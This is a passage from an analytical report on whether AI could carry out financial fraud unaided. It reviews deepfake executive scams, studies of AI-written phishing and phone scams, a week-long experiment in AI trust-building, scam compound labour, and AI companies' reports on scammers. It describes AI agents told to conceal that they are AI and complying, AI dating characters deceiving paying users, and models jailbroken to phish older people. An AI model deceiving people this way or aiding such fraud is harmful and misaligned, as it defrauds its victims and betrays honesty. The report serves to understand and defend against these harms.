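companies paid. "Thousands" of targets means at least 2,000, which would put the success rate at around 1 per cent or lower. This is a crude estimate. Prosecutors may have listed the larger losses, in which case more companies paid smaller amounts.

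Most of the targets probably ignored the first email and never heard a voice, so the low rate doesn't mean that cloned voices fail 99 times in 100. It does suggest that the group made its money by trying a great many companies. A language model can send tailored emails to thousands of strangers for little money, so that part of the fraud would suit an AI acting alone better than the laundering would.

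One failed theft in the same case bears directly on the argument about Arup. Edelson reports that in October 2024 an employee at a large New York investment firm received a message from the supposed chief executive about a deal that required a nondisclosure agreement. The employee contacted the supposed lawyer and authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment. The employee was fully deceived, and the firm kept its money because a second group could block the payment. This is the best evidence in either case for the importance of payment controls, though it doesn't prove that Arup lacked them.

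### The attempts on WPP and Ferrari

Two other companies escaped in 2024 because the fraudsters failed to convince the person they targeted. Prakash lists the advertising group WPP among the targets of deepfake fraud, and the Guardian described the attempt in May 2024. The fraudsters opened a WhatsApp account with a public photograph of WPP's chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting with the head of one of the group's agencies. In the meeting they used a cloned voice and YouTube footage of another senior executive, while someone posing as Read stayed off camera and typed in the chat window. They asked the agency head to set up a new business, aiming to get money and personal details.

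The chat window let a person type the replies that recorded footage couldn't give, and a language model could now do that typing. WPP credited the vigilance of its staff, including the executive the fraudsters had approached, but did not say what gave the impostors away.

The Ferrari attempt is more informative because the target's response is known. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive had received WhatsApp messages, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, about a confidential acquisition. The messages came from an unfamiliar number and mentioned a nondisclosure agreement. A caller then convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent and said he was using a different phone because the matter was so sensitive.

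This impostor could hold a conversation, unlike those in the Arup video. The executive noticed that the voice sounded slightly mechanical. He asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

The question worked because the answer wasn't in any public recording of Vigna. A better voice clone would have removed the mechanical sound, but the caller still wouldn't have known the title. A fraudster, whether a person or an AI, would have needed access to Vigna's private conversations to answer.

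## Experiments on whether AI can win trust and compliance by conversation

The Ferrari impostor failed because he was imitating a real man whose private memories he lacked. A romance-baiting scammer invents a character whom the victim has never met, so almost any answer will do if it fits what the character said before. The scammer then mostly has to write friendly messages for days or weeks, which language models do very well. If an AI can keep this up without a person checking its replies, it can handle the trust stage of a profitable fraud on its own.

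### The seven-day experiment

Gressel and colleagues, who also interviewed scam workers, tested whether an AI could win volunteers' trust and compliance by conversation in an experiment published in December 2025. They enrolled 32 people from the first author's university and connected networks. Ten withdrew, leaving 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries, aged from 18 to over 65. The researchers told participants the study was about how people form relationships online, and gave each two partners to chat with on WhatsApp for a week. Participants believed both partners were human, but one was an AI. They had to chat with each for at least 15 minutes a day, using only text.

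The AI and the human partner both followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, starting with small talk and moving on to more personal subjects. On the fourth day the AI claimed to have a fever and a sore throat, to win sympathy. On the fifth it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app, and on the last day it asked the participant to download and review that app. The human partner recommended a puzzle app. Both apps were harmless, and installing one stood in for installing the fake investment platform that a real scammer would recommend.

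People would soon recognise an ordinary chatbot, because it replies instantly, at length and without mistakes, and it never writes first. Gressel and colleagues therefore built an agent with several parts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the messages, while GPT-4o summarised the chats and took over during outages.

The agent's memory came from new instructions each morning, which contained its character's life story, the day's topics, a summary of every earlier day's chat and the last 20 messages. Software then split each reply into short messages, loosened the punctuation, added small typing errors and delayed it, sometimes for minutes. If the participant went quiet, the agent sent a casual message only if a language model judged that they seemed open to more conversation and had not signed off. The agent also went offline overnight.

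The agent posed as a freelance software engineer from Mumbai when talking to women and as a social media consultant from Delhi when talking to men. One line in its instructions, telling it not to reveal that it was an AI, was enough to override the models' training to disclose this. In a separate test, the researchers put five direct challenges, such as "Are you a bot?", to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, repeating each one 20 times. None of the models ever admitted to being an AI.

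### Trust and compliance after a week

At the end, participants rated both partners on statements taken from three standard questionnaires. The Specific Interpersonal Trust Scale covers reliability (would this person keep a promise?) and emotional trust (could I confide in them?). The Virtual Environment Interpersonal Trust Scale covers trust online, and the Connection During Conversations Scale covers how close the participant felt to the partner. The researchers averaged the answers into an overall score and compared each participant's two scores with a paired t-test:

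$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average difference between a participant's score for the AI and for the human, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $n$ is 22. A large $t$ means the gap is consistent across participants.

The AI scored higher overall (p = 0.007), meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about seven times in a thousand if the kind of partner made no difference. The advantage was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and connection (p = 0.020). The AI also scored higher on reliability (p = 0.076) and online trust (p = 0.085), but these differences were not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The evidence that people felt the AI listened to them is therefore stronger than the evidence that they thought it more dependable, and someone deciding whether to hand over savings probably needs to feel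 both.

Participants also sent the AI 70 to 80 per cent of all their messages. When the partners asked them to install an app, 46 per cent (about ten people) did so for the AI and 18 per cent (about four) for the human.

Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but give no p-value with it. Every participant received both requests, so what matters is how many obeyed one partner and not the other. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, then six people obeyed only the AI and nobody obeyed only the human. An exact test on that split gives

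$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.03$$

If nobody obeyed both partners, the split is ten to four and p rises to about 0.18. On statistical grounds alone, the compliance result is therefore less certain than the trust result.

### How far the result can be trusted

The different apps are an obvious problem. The AI asked for help with a friend's productivity app that it had been talking about for two days, while the human suggested a puzzle app with a different excuse. Some people may have found one request more appealing than the other. Giving both partners the same app and story, or swapping the apps for half the participants, would have settled this.

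The human partners were also much weaker opponents than real scammers. They had six hours' training and chatted as part of their normal jobs, while workers in scam compounds have months of practice and may face violence if they miss a target. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that a real syndicate would probably do better. But this isn't a reason to discount all of the AI's advantage, because much of it seems to come from patience and constant attention. One participant called the AI "a very good listener", and an AI can give that kind of attention to any number of people at once.

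Participants had agreed to talk to strangers, and the partners introduced themselves as members of the study team. A request to install an app looks much safer when it comes from someone a university has vouched for. The AI and the human both had this advantage, so it probably raised compliance with both but doesn't explain why the AI did better. Participants were also required to chat every day, so the partners didn't have to work to keep a stranger interested. Ten people left for lack of time or interest, and a scammer would have lost them too.

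Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the chats must have contained real clues. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result mainly to hindsight, but hindsight alone can't tell people which partner to pick. Most of the Czech listeners, too, recognised the cloned voice message only once they knew it was there. Some of Gressel and colleagues' participants became suspicious during the week, but nearly all of those who did accepted the AI's explanations. When it forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, apologising for being forgetful was enough to allay suspicion.

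Despite all this, the experiment is good evidence that a language model from early 2025 could keep up a false identity for a week, mostly with educated adults, and win at least as much trust as briefly trained people did. No person wrote its replies, although people designed the character, planned the week, found the participants and read the chats twice a day for signs of distress. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with a 2026 model. Newer models would probably converse better, but people would also be more used to the idea that a stranger online might be an AI.

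### Targeted emails

Phishing experiments usually measure whether people click a link, a smaller step than installing an app, but some involve far more people. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that automates spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to the recipient. GPT-4o searched the web for each person and compiled a profile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it to write an email. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88 per cent of people and described the wrong person for 4 per cent. Each email cost about four cents, while a person needed 34 minutes to do the same research and writing.

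The 101 participants were students and others connected with universities. They had signed up for what the researchers described as a study of targeted marketing emails. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The table gives the share of each group that clicked.

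| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | Czybik and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Targeted, written by people | 54% | 24.2% |
| Targeted, AI alone | 54% | 10.0% |
| Targeted, AI with human corrections | 56% | Not tested |

The AI matched human experts in the earlier experiment but did much worse than a person in the later one, partly because the human competition was stronger. In the earlier experiment, Heiding and colleagues' experts wrote a single email for everyone in their group, inviting students of any subject to join a research project, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. In the later German study, a senior security researcher wrote individual emails to 100 people, spending seven minutes on each. The groups in the earlier experiment were also small, with only about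 25 people each, so one click moved the result by four percentage points.

Czybik and colleagues also used weaker AI models, small open-weight ones that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. The largest had 14 billion parameters, and the whole job ran on one graphics processor and cost about $120 for 4,010 emails. ChatGPT produced better profiles when they tried it informally. The small models may be more relevant to a rogue AI, because no company could cut off its access to them.

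In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, personalisation multiplied clicks by roughly one and a half to two among staff who had public information online. About 7 per cent of these staff clicked on the AI's generic email and about 5 per cent on the human-written one. The paper says that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this overstates the effect because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information online, who clicked less. The lower estimate is also approximate, since the comparison groups had only about 300 people each.

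The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the click rates. However, the researchers had the university's spam filter let all their emails through, and they read every email before sending it and removed four. An AI working alone would have to get past filters and catch its own mistakes. The filter would probably have blocked few of the emails, since the university's security systems flagged only one of the 3,949 emails the researchers tested.

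A third experiment involved older people, whom fraudsters often target. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 members of two seniors' groups in California. Twelve people (11 per cent) clicked. Eight of the twelve successful emails came from Meta's model and none from OpenAI's or DeepSeek's, but the numbers are too small to rank the models. The experiment didn't include emails written by people for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI made the recipients any easier to deceive.

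These emails are older than some of the publication dates suggest. The journal version of the 2024 experiment, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates from the same number of people and is not a replication with newer models. In a still earlier experiment, which Czybik and colleagues summarise, emails by GPT-4 got clicks from up to 44 per cent of people, while carefully manipulative emails written by humans got clicks from up to 79 per cent. AI has probably closed much of that gap since then, but the experiments differ in participants and methods, so the rate of improvement is hard to estimate.

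### Phone calls

Two experiments from 2024 tested AI systems that could talk on the phone, and each covered a part of the fraud that the other left out.

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI could persuade people to reveal sensitive information through voice phishing, or "vishing". Their system transcribed what the person said, had GPT-4-Turbo write a reply, and read the reply aloud in a synthetic voice. They recruited 240 people online to play employees of a fictional company and gave them fictional sensitive information. The AI got that information from 52 per cent of them. It succeeded with 77 per cent of those who had received no warning about such calls and 33 per cent of those who had received the strongest warning. A successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

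The high rates are hard to apply to real life because participants were protecting made-up data for a made-up employer, and some may have thought that answering the caller's questions was part of the exercise. The effect of the warnings is more informative, since all participants were in the same exercise. Even with the strongest warning, a third of people still gave the information away.

*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested whether an AI agent could carry out the practical steps of a scam, but not whether it could persuade a victim. A researcher played a gullible victim who gave up passwords and security codes when asked. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, then had to use them on real websites. It attempted five scams, five times each.

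| Task | Successful runs | Actions needed | Cost per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a Gmail login | 3 of 5 | 5 | $0.28 |
| Steal an Instagram login | 2 of 5 | 4 | $0.19 |
| Move cryptocurrency out of a wallet | 2 of 5 | 16 | $0.12 |
| Pose as a tax official and obtain a gift card | 1 of 5 | 13 | $0.17 |
| Transfer money from a Bank of America account | 1 of 5 | 26 | $2.51 |

The agent succeeded in 36 per cent of the runs, and each success cost under $0.75 on average, not counting the failed runs. If a failed bank transfer cost as much as a successful one, each successful theft would have cost about $12.50 with the failures included, which is still very little. Many runs failed because the agent misheard a password or username, and it also struggled with the bank's complicated website.

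Agents have become far better at using websites since 2024, so these success rates are out of date, but the method is still relevant. In the bank transfer, the agent got the "victim's" password and a code, then logged in and sent the money itself. An AI that steals access this way doesn't have to persuade anyone to make a payment. It still needs an account to receive the money, but Fang and colleagues' agent only had to search for a recipient on the bank's website and select it.

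### When participants had money to lose

The largest experiment also comes closest to an actual payment. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial part, participants split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then chatted with the AI, which had been secretly told to promote one fund, while others read cards that favoured one fund. After settling on a final split, participants received a small bonus ($1 in the American version), which they could keep or stake on that split.

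Of the participants who talked to an AI instructed to manipulate them, 713 out of 1,144 (62 per cent) staked some of the bonus, compared with 531 out of 1,020 (52 per cent) of those who only read the cards. When the AI had the same secret goal but was told not to deceive, 60 per cent staked some of the bonus, which was not significantly different from the 62 per cent for the manipulative version.

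The AI changed people's opinions much more than it changed what they did with their money. Among participants who at first preferred the fund that the AI or the cards argued against, 65 per cent switched after talking to the manipulative AI, compared with 35 per cent after reading the cards. This gap was 30 percentage points, while the gap for the bonus was 10. In the other parts of the study, Akbulut and colleagues asked people to give up some of their bonus for a political donation or a trial of a food supplement. The AI did not significantly increase either, although it changed people's political opinions.

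Even the 10-point gap is weak evidence about fraud. Participants knew they were talking to an AI on what they took to be a test version of an investment service. They were risking money the researchers had just given them, and the American and British participants could lose at most half of it. The study does show, with many participants and a recent model, that winning an argument doesn't necessarily get someone to pay.

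### From a click to a transfer of savings

A click takes a second and seems harmless. Installing an app takes a little longer, but the owner can delete it. Transferring savings is slow, frightening and hard to undo, and a large loss usually involves several payments. Each payment gives the victim another chance to look up the investment, talk to a relative or lose their nerve.

Nobody reviews a click, but other people can also step in before money is sent, as when a bank refuses a payment. A retired doctor aged 85, who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's experiment, told them that a real scam had recently persuaded him fully, and that he kept his money only because his bank refused to make the payment. The investment firm in the New York indictment kept its money in much the same way. Experiments that stop at the click or the app don't measure this protection.

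For a phishing email, the chance of an actual theft is a product of several chances:

$$P(\text{theft}) = P(\text{click}) \times P(\text{agrees to pay} \mid \text{click}) \times P(\text{payment succeeds} \mid \text{agrees})$$

Czybik and colleagues' experiment measures only the first factor. The fraud could be profitable even if the other two were very small. At three cents an email and a click rate of 10 per cent, each click costs 30 cents. If one person in a thousand who clicked lost $1,000, the fraudster would spend $300 on emails for each theft, leaving $700 before the costs of websites, bank accounts and laundering.

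The same reasoning applies to long conversations. Gressel and colleagues measured how an average participant behaved, but a scammer can approach thousands of people, drop the doubtful ones and concentrate on a few who are lonely, trusting and well off. The scammer can also take months instead of a week, and begin with a deposit small enough to seem safe. The 46 per cent measures a different act in different people, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what an AI could achieve.

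Experiments are unlikely ever to measure the last step, getting a victim to hand over money, directly because no ethics board would allow researchers to take volunteers' savings. The best evidence about that step comes from actual scams, where real money is at stake and scammers have to decide whether to trust an AI with the final conversation.

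## What AI does and what people do in working scam operations

In the romance-baiting operations that researchers know best, workers use language models to write to victims, and senior staff take over to ask for large sums. The evidence comes from former insiders and from AI companies that caught scammers using their models. The main exception is a network of fake dating apps, reported in September 2026, where AI characters chatted with paying users without a person writing the messages.

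### The division of labour in a scam compound

Gressel and colleagues interviewed their 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 had done low-level work, mostly as victims of trafficking, and 30 had held more senior jobs such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers found the interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts. For safety, they took notes instead of recording the interviews, so nobody else can check the notes against a recording.

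Researchers worked out the full structure of one scam division in Myanmar, which had about 300 staff. Trafficking victims sketched its floor plans, and its personnel staff confirmed the numbers. About 260 of the 300 staff (87 per cent) did the hook and line work. The other 40 or so handled the sinker stage, managed the division, laundered the money and ran the technology.

A worker at the hook stage registers social media accounts, often with identities bought for $70 to $100, and sends strangers messages that seem to have reached the wrong number. If someone replies, the worker has to learn their name, age, job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. The team then drops people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts.

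The line stage lasts weeks or months, and the worker follows a playbook. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. Managers chose that industry because most men wouldn't ask about the details and a woman with her own money wouldn't seem to be after theirs. If the victim wants a video call, the worker uses face-swapping software or brings in a stand-in for a few minutes.

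Once the victim trusts the character, the worker must hand the conversation to a senior specialist, who gets the victim to invest through a fake trading platform. The platform often allows a small withdrawal to convince the victim that it works. The specialist then presses for larger deposits. When the victim tries to take the money out, the platform demands fees or reports an error. One worker had heard from a team leader that a copy of such a platform cost a little over $200 on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site.

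The 87 per cent figure describes the staff of a single division, so Gressel and colleagues apply it too broadly when they write that 87 per cent of "scam labor" is ready for automation. It is also a headcount, which doesn't measure how difficult or valuable the work is. If software replaced all 260 hook and line workers, the syndicate would still need most of the other 40, who take the money and keep it. An AI with no human partners would have to replace those 40 as well.

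### How workers use language models

In late 2024 the researchers began asking insiders about AI. All 34 people they interviewed from then on said their operation used ChatGPT every day. Thirty mentioned instructions to access it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Managers feared government surveillance, so they told workers to avoid Chinese models.

Workers mostly use AI by copying and pasting. They paste in the victim's latest messages, or the whole chat, and ask for a reply. They also write rough drafts and ask ChatGPT to make them sound like an "upper-class professional" or translate them into Arabic, Spanish or French. At least three quarters of the 34 described uses like these. Fewer than 35 per cent described attempts at automation, such as having one worker use AI replies to keep up several chats at once.

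Nobody reported AI running the whole scam, or even the whole line stage. Some reports described automated first contact, and Gressel and colleagues say they saw automation spreading into the early part of the line stage over the previous year. The 34 insiders weren't a random sample, so their agreement doesn't prove that every compound uses ChatGPT. Their accounts also stop in 2025, before the current generation of models.

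At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber, who works on adversary intelligence at TD Bank, demonstrated software that criminals sell to scam gangs. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) reports that Huber stressed that the tools do not automate the scam but "help some poor person do the scamming". One app, Editone, combines the victim's profile with that of the scammer's invented character to make replies more convincing, and can also clone voices. Another tracks each victim through the stages of the fraud and sets daily contact targets, with punishments for workers who miss them.

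Witts's article is a short trade press report. *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana* (Seals, 2026), in the trade publication Dark Reading, covered the same talk but concentrated on kits for beating identity checks. Huber has spent years watching criminal channels on Telegram, so he has a good view of what is on sale but a less direct view of how a compound uses what it buys. A gang that had built its own automated system would also have no reason to advertise it.

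### Why syndicates still use people

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for model use. Compounds pay many workers little or nothing and charge them inflated prices that keep them in debt. One insider's bill included a charge for "breathing seaside air". In *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026), Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, said syndicates also have less reason to automate because they sometimes collect a ransom when they let a worker go. He suggested that they may not yet feel forced to automate.

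If scam compounds lack automation because of cost, that lack is weak evidence about what AI can do. A syndicate weighs the cost of a language model against that of a captive worker, but an AI acting on its own has no captive workers and would have to talk to victims itself. The seven-day experiment suggests that it could do so well enough.

Scam operations keep people in the sinker stage for a different reason, which is that insiders consider the work too important to leave to software. All 145 insiders said that senior specialists handled this stage, since a mistake there could waste weeks of work. The specialist has to improvise, notice when the victim is losing confidence and answer objections at once. The insiders' judgement about the software's ability deserves some weight, because the industry loses money when it is wrong. But most of the people interviewed had never done the job, and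 were presumably repeating what their managers believed about the models of the time.

The division of work between AI and people could change quickly. Gressel and colleagues expect falling model prices and police raids on compounds to push syndicates towards automation. Erin West, a former California prosecutor who now runs the anti-scam organisation Operation Shamrock, told Greenberg that a syndicate using AI could work from a two-bedroom apartment. Compounds are large and conspicuous, and West called them investigators' "big window" into the trade.

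### The scams OpenAI found

OpenAI can read what scammers type into ChatGPT. Its *Scam operations* (2025) reports that every scam operation the company had banned that year used AI mainly to work faster and on a larger scale. Most requests were for simple jobs such as translation. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes an earlier case in which accounts apparently based in Cambodia used ChatGPT to translate and write short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English.

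One of the more inventive groups sent text messages inviting Americans to join WhatsApp groups, where about half a dozen members seemed to be discussing investments. One member posed as an expert and the others as investors, some keener than others. The scammers had written every part and translated the whole conversation from Chinese at once. OpenAI could see both the scammers' side and the targets' side because one of the text messages happened to reach an OpenAI investigator.

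Scammers also used ChatGPT to run the workplace. A centre in Myanmar had it draw up schedules and assign desks and dormitory places. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described a network in or near Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds, that used ChatGPT to record workers' debts, salary deductions and fines, and to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs with free flights and meals. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. These records come from a separate source and match what the insiders said about forced labour.

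The most automated scam in these OpenAI reports targeted men in Indonesia. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) calls it Operation "Date Bait". The scammers, very probably in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating and escort service and paid to show them on social media to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Anyone who clicked reached a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked what kind of woman and relationship the man wanted, then sent him to Telegram with a promotional code.

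On Telegram, automated software and workers using ChatGPT both handled the conversation with the man. The "receptionist" later passed him to a "mentor", a human scammer who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. These urged him to complete paid "missions", such as buying a VIP card or putting down a hotel deposit. Finally, the scammers invented fees to extract a large last payment, which they called the "kill". ChatGPT also produced daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and the amount the scammers hoped to take at the end.

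AI made the first contact without help, but people worked with AI on everything that involved money. OpenAI also says targeted advertising seems to have been a key reason people engaged, so an AI acting alone would need an advertising account and a way to pay for ads before it earned anything.

The scam's earnings are uncertain. OpenAI says it was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this, and workers with quotas may exaggerate to their supervisors. OpenAI reproduces only one demand for payment, for 20.5 million rupiah, and wrongly converts it to $12,000. At the exchange rate of the time, it was about $1,200.

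### Anthropic's dating apps

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes another tool for human scammers, a Telegram bot for romance scams that gave users access to several AI models. It advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning the one with the most emotional intelligence. Users could ask the bot for a compliment to send to a victim or for an improved profile picture. It had more than 10,000 monthly users, presumably scammers and not their victims, and a person still had to run each scam.

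The network Anthropic reported in September 2026 is much closer to what an AI might do alone. A Chinese app studio had built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as entirely human. About three quarters of the profiles users saw belonged to characters played by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters exchanged roughly 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people.

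That comes to about 94 messages per user in two weeks, enough for what seems like a real relationship to develop. For comparison, SC Media's *Black Hat, Phishing, AI benefits/risks* describes scam chats in which the request for money came after about 60 exchanges.

No person wrote the characters' messages. Their instructions were never to reveal that they were automated, to avoid requests for photos or video calls, and to move each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software faked likes and profile visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

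The studio paid real people for the jobs Claude couldn't do. These gig workers made live video calls and followed users on social media, which helped convince doubters that the apps were genuine. They wrote little themselves, because a smaller AI model generated three replies and they tapped one.

These apps charged for the conversation itself, unlike a romance-baiting scam. Users had a limited number of messages and bought more with in-app coins. They never had to make one large payment, so the studio didn't need a senior specialist to talk them through it. I think this is the best evidence so far that AI can both gain users' trust and get them to pay in a working fraud, provided each payment is small and the app collects it automatically.

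However, Anthropic does not say how much money the apps made or how many of the 25,000 people paid anything. The studio's staff also did a lot that the characters did not. They got the apps past Apple's and Google's reviewers with features that switched on only during a review, set up outside companies to process payments, and bought access to Claude through resellers to get around Anthropic's ban on customers in China. An AI could have written the code for much of this, and the studio did use Claude to help build the apps, but the studio supplied the business that received the money.

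### What AI companies can and cannot see

An AI company can see what a scammer asks its model to do, and these requests can reveal details such as staff records and the planned size of the final theft. Some users in the Date Bait network gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. But the company usually can't see whether the scammer sent a message the model wrote, what happened after the chat with the victim moved elsewhere, or whether any money arrived. It also can't see what the scammer does with another company's model. The dating app studio used at least three models, each for a different job.

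A friendly conversation also looks the same whether or not a scammer is behind it. Anthropic says the instructions to the dating characters read like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and that no exchange on its own revealed the deception or the charges. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters, made by Meta, Google and OpenAI, and none flagged any of the conversations. If a person takes over before the first mention of money, the model never handles the part that most clearly looks like fraud.

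Anthropic told Greenberg that it had since added new fraud detection, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97 per cent of its simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that these tests probably included the request for money, which is much easier to recognise. In their own recent tests, Claude Opus 5 admitted to being an AI when told that using AI to deceive people was unethical, but never when simply asked whether it was a bot, which a victim is far more likely to ask. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't admit it in either case.

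AI companies discovered several of these scams through tips. WhatsApp alerted OpenAI to the Poipet network, and an independent researcher led Anthropic to the Telegram bot. The companies can report only the scams they find, which are likely to be the carelessly run ones. OpenAI's statement that scammers mainly use AI for scale and efficiency therefore describes the groups it caught. A fully automated scam could run on an open-weight model on the scammer's own computer, where no AI company would see it.

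The security company Group-IB says that criminals increasingly run such models themselves, but that fully autonomous AI cybercrime has not yet arrived and that AI-assisted scam call centres still rely on people at critical stages. Its account of these limits is more persuasive because Group-IB sells protection against this kind of crime and so has little reason to play down the threat.

Independent researchers struggle to fill this gap because few complete transcripts of these scams exist. *Victim as a Service* (2025) introduces Chatterbox, a system that uses a language model to play the victim and keep scammers talking so that researchers can study them. More systems like this could eventually show how often no human is on the scammer's side of the conversation.

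### What cheap conversation changes

Older scams show why the effort of conversation matters. Many began with an email about a fortune trapped in West Africa, which most people recognised as a fraud at once. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) found that 51 per cent of the scam emails in one online collection named Nigeria as the source of the money, although the scammers could have named any country.

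Herley argues that the scammer wants most people to ignore the email. Sending it costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence that takes up the scammer's time. The targets who waste the most time are those who write back for weeks and then refuse to pay. An absurd story puts them off at the start, so the people who reply are unusually likely to send money. With a more believable email, the scammer would find more victims but earn less.

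Suppose that a share $d$ of the people a scammer could talk to would eventually pay. Each of them brings a net gain $G$, and each conversation with someone who won't pay costs $C$. Talking to everyone is profitable if

$$dG - (1-d)C > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad d > \frac{C}{G + C}$$

If one person in a hundred pays, a scam is profitable only when the gain from that person is more than 99 times the cost of a failed conversation. Suppose, for illustration, that the gain is $5,000 and a failed conversation costs $50 in a worker's time. The scammer then needs about one payer in 100 people to break even. If an AI cuts the cost to 50 cents, about one in 10,000 is enough.

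A scammer whose conversations take little labour can therefore keep talking to sceptics, people who seldom reply and people with modest savings, whom a compound would drop in the first few days. The opening message can also be believable, because replies from people who won't pay no longer take much work to handle. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan predicted this in April 2023 in *LLMs and Phishing*, an essay on Schneier on Security. They argued that the work of persuading people limited scams more than the number of replies did, and that one person with a laptop would soon run hundreds or thousands of scams at once. The dating apps have reached that scale in conversations, though a whole studio runs them.

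Using AI to talk to victims also weakens a defence that Herley proposed, which was to flood scammers with plausible people who would never pay. Each fake victim wastes hours of paid or forced labour if a human worker does the talking, but only a little computing time if an AI does.

However, $C$ includes everything the scammer spends on a person who doesn't pay, and cheap messages reduce only part of it. If senior specialists still make the final request, someone who chats with an AI for a month and then refuses to invest will waste a specialist's time. The syndicate still has to filter people, but it can do so late in the conversation, when it knows far more about them than it could learn from an email reply. It could use something like the "kill" values in the Indonesian scam to decide which victims are worth a specialist's attention.

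An AI working alone would have no specialists to pay and could make the final request itself, or collect many small payments as the dating apps did. It would still face the work and expense of getting the money after the victim agrees. Herley points out that few programs "output cash". Criminals can steal passwords by the million, but they have to recruit and manage money mules to empty the accounts.

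## Receiving, laundering and spending stolen money

When a victim pays by bank transfer, the bank can freeze the receiving account and the police can look for its owner. Scammers therefore usually receive the money in other people's accounts, move it on quickly and often convert it into cryptocurrency. An AI with no human partner would have to arrange all this too, unless its victims paid in cryptocurrency from the start.

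### Money mules

Many of the receiving accounts belong to money mules, some of whom take part knowingly. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, described Chinese-language laundering networks in a January 2026 report that Asia Times reprinted. Brokers in these networks advertise for people willing to rent out their bank accounts, digital wallets or accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. The advertisements state that the account holder will bear all legal consequences and losses if the authorities intervene.

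Other mules are victims themselves. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), on complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes an elderly person in Missouri who was buying a property in March 2025. The buyer followed instructions in an email that seemed to come from the company handling the sale, and wired more than $1.3 million to an account chosen by a fraudster. The account's owner had fallen for an overpayment scam, in which a fraudster sends someone too much money and asks them to pass on the excess, and had been told to send $1 million to Hong Kong.

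An AI could probably recruit a mule like this, since doing so requires only deception. But the mule's account may not stay usable for long. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The bank had already frozen the account because of the Missouri case, so it questioned the transfer, and the sending bank recalled the money. An AI that relied on deceived mules would have to keep finding new ones.

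### Identity checks and forged documents

The alternative is to open an account under a false name. Banks and exchanges usually ask new customers for a picture of an identity document, and often for a live picture or video of their face to compare with it. AI can now help fake both the document and the face.

In November 2024, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) warned banks about fraud involving deepfakes. Banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, and many of the cases involved altered or invented identity documents. FinCEN also said that criminals had opened accounts with identities they had probably made using generative AI, and had used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds.

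This is good evidence that AI can help with receiving stolen money, which it apparently didn't do in the Arup theft. However, FinCEN didn't publish a success rate, and people ran these schemes. They could choose which banks to target and could supply stolen personal details that matched a real customer.

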